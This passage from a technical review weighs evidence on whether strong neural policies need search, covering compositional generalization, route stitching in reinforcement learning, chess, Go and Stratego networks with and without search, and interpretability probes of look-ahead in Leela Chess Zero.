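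The network did much worse when it had to give the final string at once, failing on new chains even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. A network that can apply F and then G in a single pass may need a second copy of one of them to apply G and then F. The network did succeed on chains of two functions when one changed the symbols and the other changed their order. After training on 250 of these 625 chains, it could handle the rest. These two functions hardly interact, since one depends only on what a symbol is and the other only on its position.

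Ramesh and colleagues also looked inside a one-layer network that wrote out its steps. One part of the layer picked out the name of the next function, and another part applied it. The network could therefore produce new sequences of operations without comparing alternatives. This is clear evidence against the third premise, but only for carrying out a given chain. The input named the functions in order, so the network did not have to choose them.

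*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) builds tasks from tables of numbers called modules. Adding a few modules together produces a small network, and the learner has to reproduce that network's output from a description of the mixture. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, ordinary networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is a perfect fit) on combinations that were not in their training data. They did so whether the description was given in words, in a scrambled code or through examples.

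Larger learners did better, although they also had more room to memorize. The number of training tasks they needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can handle every combination with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, while memorizing every task takes exponentially many. They don't prove that gradient descent will find such a network. They repeated the experiments in a grid world, where the learner had to find the best policy for each combination of rewards, and got the same pattern. The grid-world results are better evidence about policies because the task description specifies the goals but not the actions, which the network must choose.

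### Which combinations training has to include

Redhardt and colleagues made recombination fail by changing which combinations of modules they used for training. A network can't learn a module that never appears. Recombination also fails if the modules fall into two groups that training never combines, because the data then fit more than one rule for combining them. A planner that learned its model from the same data would face the same ambiguity. Performance also fell when some modules appeared only rarely, but not when a few were very common.

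The number of parts can matter even if training always includes the same share of combinations. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training on a third of the possible commands. It carried out 85.1 percent of the commands it hadn't trained on when there were 180 possible commands, but 29 percent when there were 48. Each verb appeared in about ten training commands in the larger set and about four in the smaller one. With the smaller set, the robot may have had too few examples to separate the meaning of a verb from the objects that came with it.

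### Early failures on deeper problems

The best-known early test of recombination is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018. As *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains, a network receives a short instruction such as "walk left" and has to return the matching actions, in this case turning left and then walking. A learner that knows how to jump and how to walk twice should also be able to jump twice, but it can't if it treats each instruction as a single entry in a lookup table. Networks of that period often failed such tests, and many researchers concluded that networks would need special designs to recombine what they had learned.

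In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reported similar failures in much larger models. Without special training, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59 percent of the time. The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Training it to write out the intermediate steps didn't prevent this, nor did continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

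Dziri and colleagues argue that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had already seen. The partial calculations needed for a test problem appeared in the training data much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. In one set of larger problems, 82.3 percent of the correct final answers followed written working that contained an error. These results fit the third premise well, at least for those models and that kind of training.

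They also argue that errors make failure inevitable on large problems. Suppose a model makes an error at a step with probability ε and recovers with probability at most c. On long problems, its success rate then can't stay above c/(c + ε). If ε is 1 percent, this limit is about 9 percent when c is 0.1 percent, but about 91 percent when c is 10 percent. In arithmetic, a model rarely corrects a wrong digit by chance, so c is small unless the model checks its work.

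These failures are weak evidence that new, long sequences require search, though. Long multiplication has a fixed procedure, and someone who follows it never has to choose between plans. The models had failed to learn a general rule, and searching among possible next steps would have required that same rule to identify the correct one.

Newer models do much better at chaining steps. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters solved 40 to 70 percent of three-problem chains after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems, and 69 to 80 percent after training that included two-problem chains. The models had therefore learned something about combining problems that carried over to longer chains.

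### Learning to combine from rewards

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has. They first taught 25 string functions, such as one that removes repeated letters, to Llama 3.1 8B. The functions had meaningless names, so the model couldn't guess what they did. They then rewarded the model for correct answers on some of the functions, singly or in pairs, and tested it on chains of the others.

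| Functions in the chain | After practice on single functions | After practice on pairs | If errors per function were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | near 0% | about 30% | 51% |
| 4 | near 0% | about 15% | 41% |

The last column assumes that the model applies each function correctly 80 percent of the time, the rate that would produce its actual score on pairs. On longer chains, its accuracy fell faster than this column predicts. One likely reason is that some functions lengthen the string, so later functions receive longer inputs than they did during practice. Tests on pairs reveal only part of this interaction between steps.

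Practice on pairs also changed the kind of mistakes the model made. Before practice, it ignored the chain when answering more than half of the three-function problems. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly. When the team instead trained the model to imitate correct worked solutions to the same pairs, it solved only 15 percent of new pairs and at most 2.6 percent of chains of three.

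Other experiments differ on how much a model must already know about combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if its earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without them, it didn't improve at all, even though it had all the separate skills. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on chains of four string functions below 3 percent. Supervised practice on combinations raised it to about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50 percent.

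A plausible explanation is that rewards can only strengthen what a model already gets right some of the time. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs, so it earned rewards from the start. A model that begins with chains of four may almost never earn a reward. If this explanation is right, developers can teach recombination by starting with short chains, but they can't assume that a model will recombine the parts once it has learned them.

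All these string tasks state which functions to apply, but in Countdown a player has to work out how to combine given numbers to reach a target, so choosing the steps is most of the problem. Yuan and colleagues found that practice on string pairs raised accuracy on three-number Countdown from about 17 to 35 percent, although the model had never received rewards for Countdown. With four numbers, accuracy reached only about 6 percent. A model that had practised string pairs but hadn't learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

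In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on Countdown also solved problems with more numbers, using arrangements of operations absent from training. The models learned arrangements that split the work into two similar halves before they learned ones in which each step depends on a long series of others. Some arrangements remained harder than others of the same depth, so depth alone didn't explain the difficulty.

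Countdown is ambiguous evidence about reactive policies because a language model can search, in the narrow sense, by writing down one combination after another until one reaches the target. The string tasks offer no choice between combinations, so success on them can't come from comparing courses of action.

### Joining pieces of separate journeys

Suppose some of a robot's recorded journeys go from the kitchen to the hall, and others go from the hall to the garden, but none goes from the kitchen to the garden. Backward induction easily finds a route from the kitchen to the garden, because the garden can be reached from the hall and the hall from the kitchen. Reinforcement learning researchers call combining parts of recorded journeys in this way stitching.

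A simpler way to train a goal-conditioned policy is to treat each later state in a recorded journey as a goal and imitate the actions the robot took on the way there. This teaches the robot to get from the kitchen to the hall, but it gives no example of going from the kitchen to the garden. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, point out that collecting more journeys of the same kinds doesn't help, because even an infinite number of them would never include that pair of start and goal.

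They tested this in simulated mazes, where each recorded journey stayed within one region and the test goals lay in another. Most test pairs in earlier benchmarks, which had seemed to test the same ability, were in the training data. Two common kinds of policy, one of them a transformer, had trouble reaching the new goals. Neither ten times as much data nor more layers helped the transformer much.

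A small change in training improved success by a factor of up to 2.5 across ten environments. For each recorded action and goal, the program looks for a different journey that passes close to the goal, then picks a later point on that journey as a new goal. If one journey goes from the kitchen to the hall and another goes from the hall to the garden, an action from the first becomes an example of how to start from the kitchen towards the garden. The method requires some way to tell which states are close together. It joins journeys only during training, and the finished policy still chooses each action directly.

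*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that even this step isn't always necessary. In a five-by-five grid, agents learned to move two boxes to their targets with a third already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the methods without an explicit mechanism for joining journeys did nearly as well on the new task as on the old one, probably because their networks had learned to represent the different situations in a way that made the same moves apply. The earlier failures therefore reflect particular training methods and data, not a general limit on policies.

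### From near goals to far ones

A policy that can combine two routes might be able to combine many. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies policies that train only on nearby goals and must then reach distant ones. In the paper's account, the important property is planning invariance, which means that the policy chooses the same action for a distant goal as it would for a suitable waypoint on the way there.

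One way to get this property is to learn a distance d(s,g) from each state to each goal that satisfies the triangle inequality:

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

The distance to a goal is never more than the length of a route through any waypoint w. The distance from one state to another may differ from the distance back, as on a one-way street. The policy takes whichever action leaves the shortest remaining distance and, like a policy that uses Q(s,a) estimates, does so without simulation.

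Myers and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, a policy that chooses the same action for a goal as for a waypoint on the way there can learn to reach nearby goals and then reach goals at any distance. Suppose the policy acts correctly for every goal within ten metres, from every starting point. A goal almost twenty metres away has a waypoint about halfway, which is within ten metres, so the policy's action for the waypoint is correct. It chooses the same action for the goal, so it acts correctly for every goal within twenty metres, and by the same reasoning within forty, eighty and so on. The proof requires correct behaviour for nearby goals everywhere. If a robot has never learned to cross a particular bridge, every route over that bridge may fail.

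Trained networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. Myers and colleagues therefore measure the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, this fraction was about 0.8 for a network designed to satisfy the triangle inequality. If it stayed at 0.8, a policy that always reached goals at the training distance would reach about 26 percent of goals 64 times as far away. If errors were independent and any one of them were fatal, a policy with the same 80 percent success at twice the training distance would reach less than 0.1 percent of goals at 64 times that distance. Even so, a policy that keeps 80 percent of its success rate with each doubling eventually fails to reach most distant goals.

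The policy that generalized best over distance also gained least when the researchers added a planner that supplied waypoints. This is direct evidence that a reactive policy can get most of the benefit of planning in some tasks. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to ten metres away reached some that were further off, but no method kept its full success rate at those distances. Navigation also suits this approach unusually well, because a robot that reaches a waypoint can usually continue from there whatever route it took.

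### How distinct the policies for different tasks are

These results bear directly on Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, which assumes that every instance of a task needs a completely distinct policy. If the instances are the 3.2 million chains of five skills, 1,000 bits of tuning divided among them leave almost nothing for each, and an agent that provides 50 bits by searching at run time does much better.

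The result changes if the chains share their skills. Suppose training divides the 1,000 bits among the 20 skills, and each task benefits from the bits stored for all five skills it uses. Without search, each skill gets 50 bits and each task 250. If the ability to search takes 300 bits, each skill gets 35 and each task 175, plus 50 from searching, which makes 225. The policy without search now does better, although there are still 3.2 million different chains. With more than 30 skills, search would do better again. The comparison now depends on the number of skills instead of the number of chains, but it leaves out the bits needed to learn when each skill applies.

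Redhardt and colleagues define a family of tasks as compositional only if the rule for combining its parts has a fairly short description. This excludes families in which every combination behaves in its own way, which is close to what the toy model assumes. Their success therefore shows that networks can exploit shared structure when it exists, but not how many long tasks have it. In Sokoban, for example, the moves are always the same, but whether a push is safe can depend on the position of every other box.

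Language models have trouble combining some skills for similar reasons. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, often to more than 69 percent accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) got better results with programs that simulate bouncing objects, where a model could combine separate pieces of code. The paper suggests that joining modules of a program is easier than finding a new line of reasoning that combines two ideas.

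Neither *OMEGA* nor *RL Grokking Recipe* found much sign that training on old skills leads to new ones. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new kind of strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, it stayed near zero when objects had to follow qualitatively new paths, such as perfectly repeating ones. A defender of the combinatorial argument can fairly say that stored skills are not enough for these problems. But language models can search in their written reasoning, and these models still failed. Search helps only if an agent can generate the missing idea and recognize that it works.

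## Playing strength with and without search in games

Games with exact rules allow a cleaner test than most tasks, because researchers can run the same network with and without a search program and compare the results. They usually measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half a win. The expected score is about 76 percent for a 200-point lead and about 91 percent for a 400-point lead. A rating depends on the opponents a player has met, so ratings from different groups of players can differ by hundreds of points.

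### How a network learns from a search

AlphaZero trains its network to imitate its own tree search. Suppose the search runs 600 simulations from a chess position, of which 450 begin with a rook move, 120 with a pawn move and 30 with a king move. Training adjusts the network until, given only the position, it assigns those moves probabilities of roughly 75, 20 and 5 percent. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero learns the same way. A network can also learn to predict a chess engine's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move.

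The trained network can then play without the search. It can evaluate the position once and play the most probable move, or it can evaluate each legal move (usually about 30 in chess) and play the one with the highest value. Evaluating every move is a borderline case of the kind described earlier, because the network compares moves but doesn't examine the opponent's replies.

### Chess without an attached search

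Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the chess engine Stockfish's evaluations of moves. They took the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took about 24 years of computing time.

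In a tournament against other programs, the largest network earned a rating of 2,299. Stockfish earned 2,711 with the same time limit it had used to label the training data. Given that gap, the network should score only about 9 percent of the points against Stockfish. But the network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a complete sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero solved 95.6 percent with 400 simulations per move, and Stockfish solved 99.8 percent.

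Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorized most of the answers. This is strong evidence that a network can handle new positions without a search algorithm attached. However, both the puzzles and the training positions came from Lichess, so the test positions were mostly new arrangements of familiar features.

The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's labels gave a win in three moves and a win in five the same value, 100 percent, so they didn't train the network to prefer the shorter one. It could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. The robot that opens and closes a door forever has the same problem, because the actions chosen in different states don't follow a single plan. Labels that also counted the moves left until checkmate might help,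 without any search during play.

Ruoss and colleagues instead used Stockfish to choose the move when the network's top five moves all looked almost certain to win. The network also had no record of earlier positions, so they added a check for draws by repetition. Its rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess therefore includes a little help from a search program, though only in positions that were already won.

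Based on that rating, Ruoss and colleagues call the play grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the term because Lichess ratings are much higher than those from face-to-face tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times.

### Later chess networks

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used a network that matches the layout of a chessboard, with a separate input for each of the 64 squares. They trained it on games in which Leela's search had examined 600 positions per move. With one evaluation per move, it scored 2,374 on a scale that sets Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2,299, and it used about 56 times less computation per move than that network. When it evaluated every legal move, it scored 2,466.

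| Network | One evaluation | Every legal move evaluated | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, largest | not tested | 2,299 | not tested |
| Monroe and colleagues | 2,374 | 2,466 | not tested |

The last row comes from a separate tournament, so comparisons with it are approximate, but without tree search the new network plays about as well as AlphaZero's much smaller network did with 400 simulations per move. A better network can therefore replace a moderate amount of search by a weaker network, and it also makes search stronger. Monroe and colleagues' network added more than 100 points to the full Leela program, which later won several tournaments against fields that included Stockfish.

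Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the same network through self-play, with no search in this further training or in play. The best version gained about 17 points of playing strength, with a margin of error of about 8. They tested many versions, so part of that gain is probably luck. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved 96.8 percent of them but lost about 258 points, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well a network plays whole games.

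The network was much worse at finding distant checkmates than close ones. Before the extra training, it solved 99.9 percent of puzzles with a forced checkmate in one move, 92.6 percent of those with a mate in three and 58.0 percent of those with a mate in five. Longer puzzles give it more chances to err, but the individual moves also seem to get harder. Finding the first move of a mate in five leaves a mate in four, which the network solved 77.2 percent of the time. If the puzzles are otherwise similar, this implies that it found the first move about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for a mate in three.

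When the network failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71 percent of the time. A search that checked only a few candidate moves might therefore correct many of the network's mistakes.

### Adding search to the same network

The effect of search was even larger in Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the network of AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own searches without any human games. The network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it used tree search with five seconds per move. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

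Still, the network alone was almost as strong as the search-based version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which was rated 3,144. It was much weaker than the version rated 3,739 that beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles.

In Go, a ladder is a chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board. People learn to read ladders as beginners, but AlphaGo Zero understood them much later in training than many subtler ideas, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A person can follow a ladder one move at a time, but a network that evaluates the position once has to recognize the outcome from the starting position.

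These comparisons may overstate the need for search, because the networks learned to guide a search rather than to play alone. Miłosz and colleagues note that the search's simulation counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player without search. As in other imitation learning, the training games also included few of the positions that the network reaches by its own mistakes. But correcting both problems in chess gained only about 17 points. Longer training might gain more, but nothing in their result suggests that it would close a gap of several hundred points.

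More search keeps improving playing strength, but the gains shrink. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network whose rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points of that 1,593-point gain.

### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, then had saved versions of the 9 by 9 networks play with different amounts of search.

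Ten times as much computation in training allowed an agent to reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth as much search per move. An agent that needed to examine 225 positions per move would need only 15 after ten times the training. After a hundred times the training, it would need only one, the minimum, and the network would have replaced the search.

Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, and explains the result by the fact that a search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve the moves for every position that might come up. Hubinger and colleagues' model has the same trade-off, since the learning algorithm divides its tuning among many instances. But in Hex, training on some positions evidently helps with others, or it would take far more training compute to replace the same amount of search.

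The exchange rate between training and search is stated in proportions, so the absolute amounts of computation can differ greatly. Suppose training takes 10^16 operations and each move takes 10^9. Ten times as much training adds 9 × 10^16 operations and saves slightly less than 10^9 per move, so it reduces total computation only after about 100 million moves. The extra training is worthwhile for a program that plays constantly, but search takes far less computation for a problem that comes up once.

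Harder games also need far more training. The minimum training computation that produced perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that rate continued, perfect play on a 19 by 19 board would need about 280 million times as much training as on a 9 by 9 board. Jones's networks trained with search, so these figures don't separate the computation needed for the network from that needed for the search. But they suggest that replacing search completely soon becomes impractical as a task grows, at least if the standard is perfect play.

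### Where planning helped MuZero

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of a game instead of receiving the rules, and runs a tree search in that model. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different parts of the system and tested the resulting versions on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Sokoban, video games and simulated robots. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full system scores 100.

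| Use of deeper search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of lookahead in training | 46.7 |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 |
| Both uses in training, and when acting afterwards | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it in training. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright. It added little even in Sokoban, which people usually regard as a planning puzzle. Searching only two moves ahead in training produced reasonably good policies, even in Sokoban and Go.

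Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations, where it should matter most if the combinatorial argument is right. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man, then put them in new mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model improved play only very slightly, and too much search made it worse. Searching with an exact simulator instead helped somewhat more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the new kind of maze.

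The search relied on a learned policy to suggest moves and on learned values to judge the results, and neither generalized well to the new mazes. An agent that could search to the end of the game wouldn't need those estimates, but that is impossible in most long tasks. In these experiments, search therefore extended what the policy and values already got right and was not an independent source of generalization.

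### Long games without a search teacher

Chess and Go are short compared with many video games. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight for about 45 minutes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the program OpenAI Five took about 20,000 steps per game and had 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at a typical step, while a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves with around 35 options each. With 8,000 options at every step, a Dota 2 game of that length would have more than 10^78,000 possible action sequences.

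OpenAI Five played a slightly restricted version of Dota 2 at or above professional level without search. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes it as five recurrent networks, one per character, that learned by playing against current and earlier versions of themselves. Their discount factor was 1 − 1/6300, which gave rewards a horizon of about 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes of play.

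AlphaStar also chose its actions without a separate search procedure. It learned from human games and from matches within a league of competing programs. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it was rated above 99.8 percent of officially ranked players.

The number of steps overstates how many separate decisions these games require, because many steps belong to the same movement or attack. The networks also had memory and an enormous amount of practice at a single game. But no stored set of complete sequences could cover even a tiny fraction of such games, so these results are strong evidence against the version of the combinatorial argument based on the number of possible sequences.

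More recent programs have reached the top level with much less computation. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for an online strategy game in seven days on four GPUs. The policy learned only from wins and losses, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

In the board game Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. This makes search difficult, because the right move depends on what the opponent might be hiding. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore avoided search altogether, and reported that DeepMind's agent played at the level of human experts.

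Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, later found a practical way to add search. Their Stratego program, Ataraxos, learns by self-play without search. During a real game, it uses a second network to guess the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move up to 40 moves ahead, and shifts its policy towards the moves that turned out well. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

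Search raised the rating of Ataraxos from 2,095 for the network alone to 2,218, which predicts a score of about 67 percent against the network, but each move took about 300 times as long. The search also has to stay close to the network's policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from that policy, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search had become tuned to an opponent that plays like the network and its choices failed against other opponents.

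A version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side, also played human champions. The network alone won all three of its 50-game series. Against Niemeijer, it scored 55 percent without search and 67 percent in a second series with search, even though Niemeijer had already had 50 games to learn its style. In this game, a reactive policy was enough to beat the best human players, and search still made it stronger.

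### Search paid for in training

The chess networks did depend on search for their training, because Stockfish or Leela searched millions of positions to teach them. A defender of the combinatorial argument can point to this, but it doesn't show that an agent has to search for each new sequence when it acts. Ruoss and colleagues' network found the right sequences in most of the puzzle positions, although Stockfish had labelled almost none of them for its training. Unless the network searches internally, it solved these new positions using only what it had learned from earlier searches.

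The 24 years of Stockfish's computing time fit well with the claim that search has to happen at some stage. Dota 2, Stratego and Generals.io provide better evidence against this claim because their policies had no search program as a teacher. The policies learned by trial and error, so training did search for a good policy in the broad sense, but it never had to compare plans from a particular position.

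None of these chess networks cleanly tests the 2019 prediction that a DQN good at chess would plausibly need something like an internal tree search. Like a DQN, Ruoss and colleagues' network estimates the value of each move and plays the best one, but it learned those values from Stockfish instead of from its own games. Miłosz and colleagues trained their network without search, but they started from one that had already learned from search.

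The prediction is about what a network computes, and Ruoss and colleagues found one indirect hint about that. Among small networks with the same number of parameters, those with eight or more layers solved about 80 percent of puzzles, while those with two or four solved at most 55 percent. Accuracy stopped improving at around 16 layers. Extra layers would help a network look ahead if it computed one step per layer, but they would also help it build more complicated rules of thumb.

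## Whether strong policy networks search internally

Some networks play well without an attached search program, but their success supports the combinatorial argument only if they search internally. Researchers have looked for signs of internal search mainly in two networks, one that plays chess and one that solves Sokoban puzzles.

### Holding a plan and comparing plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish plans from search algorithms. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while search, in the narrow sense described earlier, means comparing several complete or partial plans and selecting the best. A network can therefore have a plan without searching, just as a commuter can know the way to work without having compared routes.

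To look for a plan inside a network, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts something from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input). A probe might predict which way a box will move twenty steps later. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't compute the answer itself, and they compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on an untrained network's activations or on the raw picture of the board.

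A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Researchers therefore change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. They may set some activations to zero, replace them with activations from a different position, or push them towards the pattern that the probe associates with another action.

A third test gives a recurrent network extra time by showing it the same position for several steps before it can act. The extra time should help a network that searches, but it should also help one that gradually improves a single plan.

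None of these tests alone can distinguish search from a very good direct mapping. To do that, researchers would need to find at least two candidate plans for the same decision, with some estimate of where each leads, and show that the choice depends on those estimates. Suppose the maze robot's network represents a western and an eastern route to the exit and selects the western one. If researchers edit only the activations that record whether the western route is open, so that it appears blocked, a network that searches should switch to the eastern route. The same kind of edit should also work in mazes absent from its training data. In a direct mapping, a similar edit might spoil the robot's choice, but there would be no reason for it to produce the next-best route so reliably.

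### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one.

The team wanted positions that rules of thumb were unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation, and removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also removed puzzles that Leela got wrong, since there was no reason to expect the right continuation in its activations. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts every move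 by either side, so the rook move is the third.

For each puzzle, the team altered the board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing its activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive other square in each puzzle had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

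The team also traced how this information reaches the first move. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between squares, and one of them often connects the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 percent to 18 percent or lower. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

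A probe based on this head identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

A stored pattern could explain part of this. A rule such as "sacrifice the knight if a rook can reach h4" would also depend on information about h4, even if the network never computed what the rook would do there. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. Some attention heads connect squares that are a rook's move apart, and others do the same for knights or bishops. When the third move was a rook move, the team blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed. They did the same with the knight and bishop heads for knight and bishop moves. In 60 percent of the puzzles tested, the effect was equivalent to the probability of the correct first move falling from 50 percent to 18 percent or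 lower. Blocking the heads for the wrong pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use the consequences of the later move when it chooses the first.

Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they tested only one line of play per puzzle. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original set, and the results were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. The study is good evidence that the network uses a short plan in some difficult positions, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary play. The team suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' chess network may have learned to look ahead too, since it has a similar design and strength.

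*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for signs that Leela looks ahead along more than one line. It used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Of the chess experiments, this one comes closest to the test for search. But the network's last step turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. The result suggests that the network looks ahead along both lines, but two separate pattern detectors could produce the same effect.

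Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The head Jenner and colleagues had identified seemed to do the same job for all these moves, which fits a reusable procedure better than a separate rule for each depth. But it mattered most for sacrifices and checkmates, while a different head was more active in other positions. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The experiments also don't show anything as extensive as the internal tree search Hubinger and colleagues predicted for a strong chess network.

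### When rules of thumb override look-ahead

Later work on Leela shows that look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the network would play if its computation stopped after a given layer. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, the early layers favoured simple captures, layer 9 favoured checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. Only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice. Most of this sequence looks more like increasingly refined rules than a search getting deeper.

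In other puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the network's final output was a different move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the team found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles, and cutting the connection from the third move to the first still lowered the correct move's probability.

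In 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had failed before but made it fail 129 that it had solved, so the preference for safe play had helped in some positions.

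The mistakes don't come from faulty training targets. The search that generates Leela's training data gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average when run on these puzzles. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network also estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. Comparing these two estimates would therefore almost always have led to the correct choice. This is strong evidence that, at least in these puzzles, the network doesn't do even a one-move search of that quality. Its look-ahead is one influence on the move, and rules of thumb can outweigh it.

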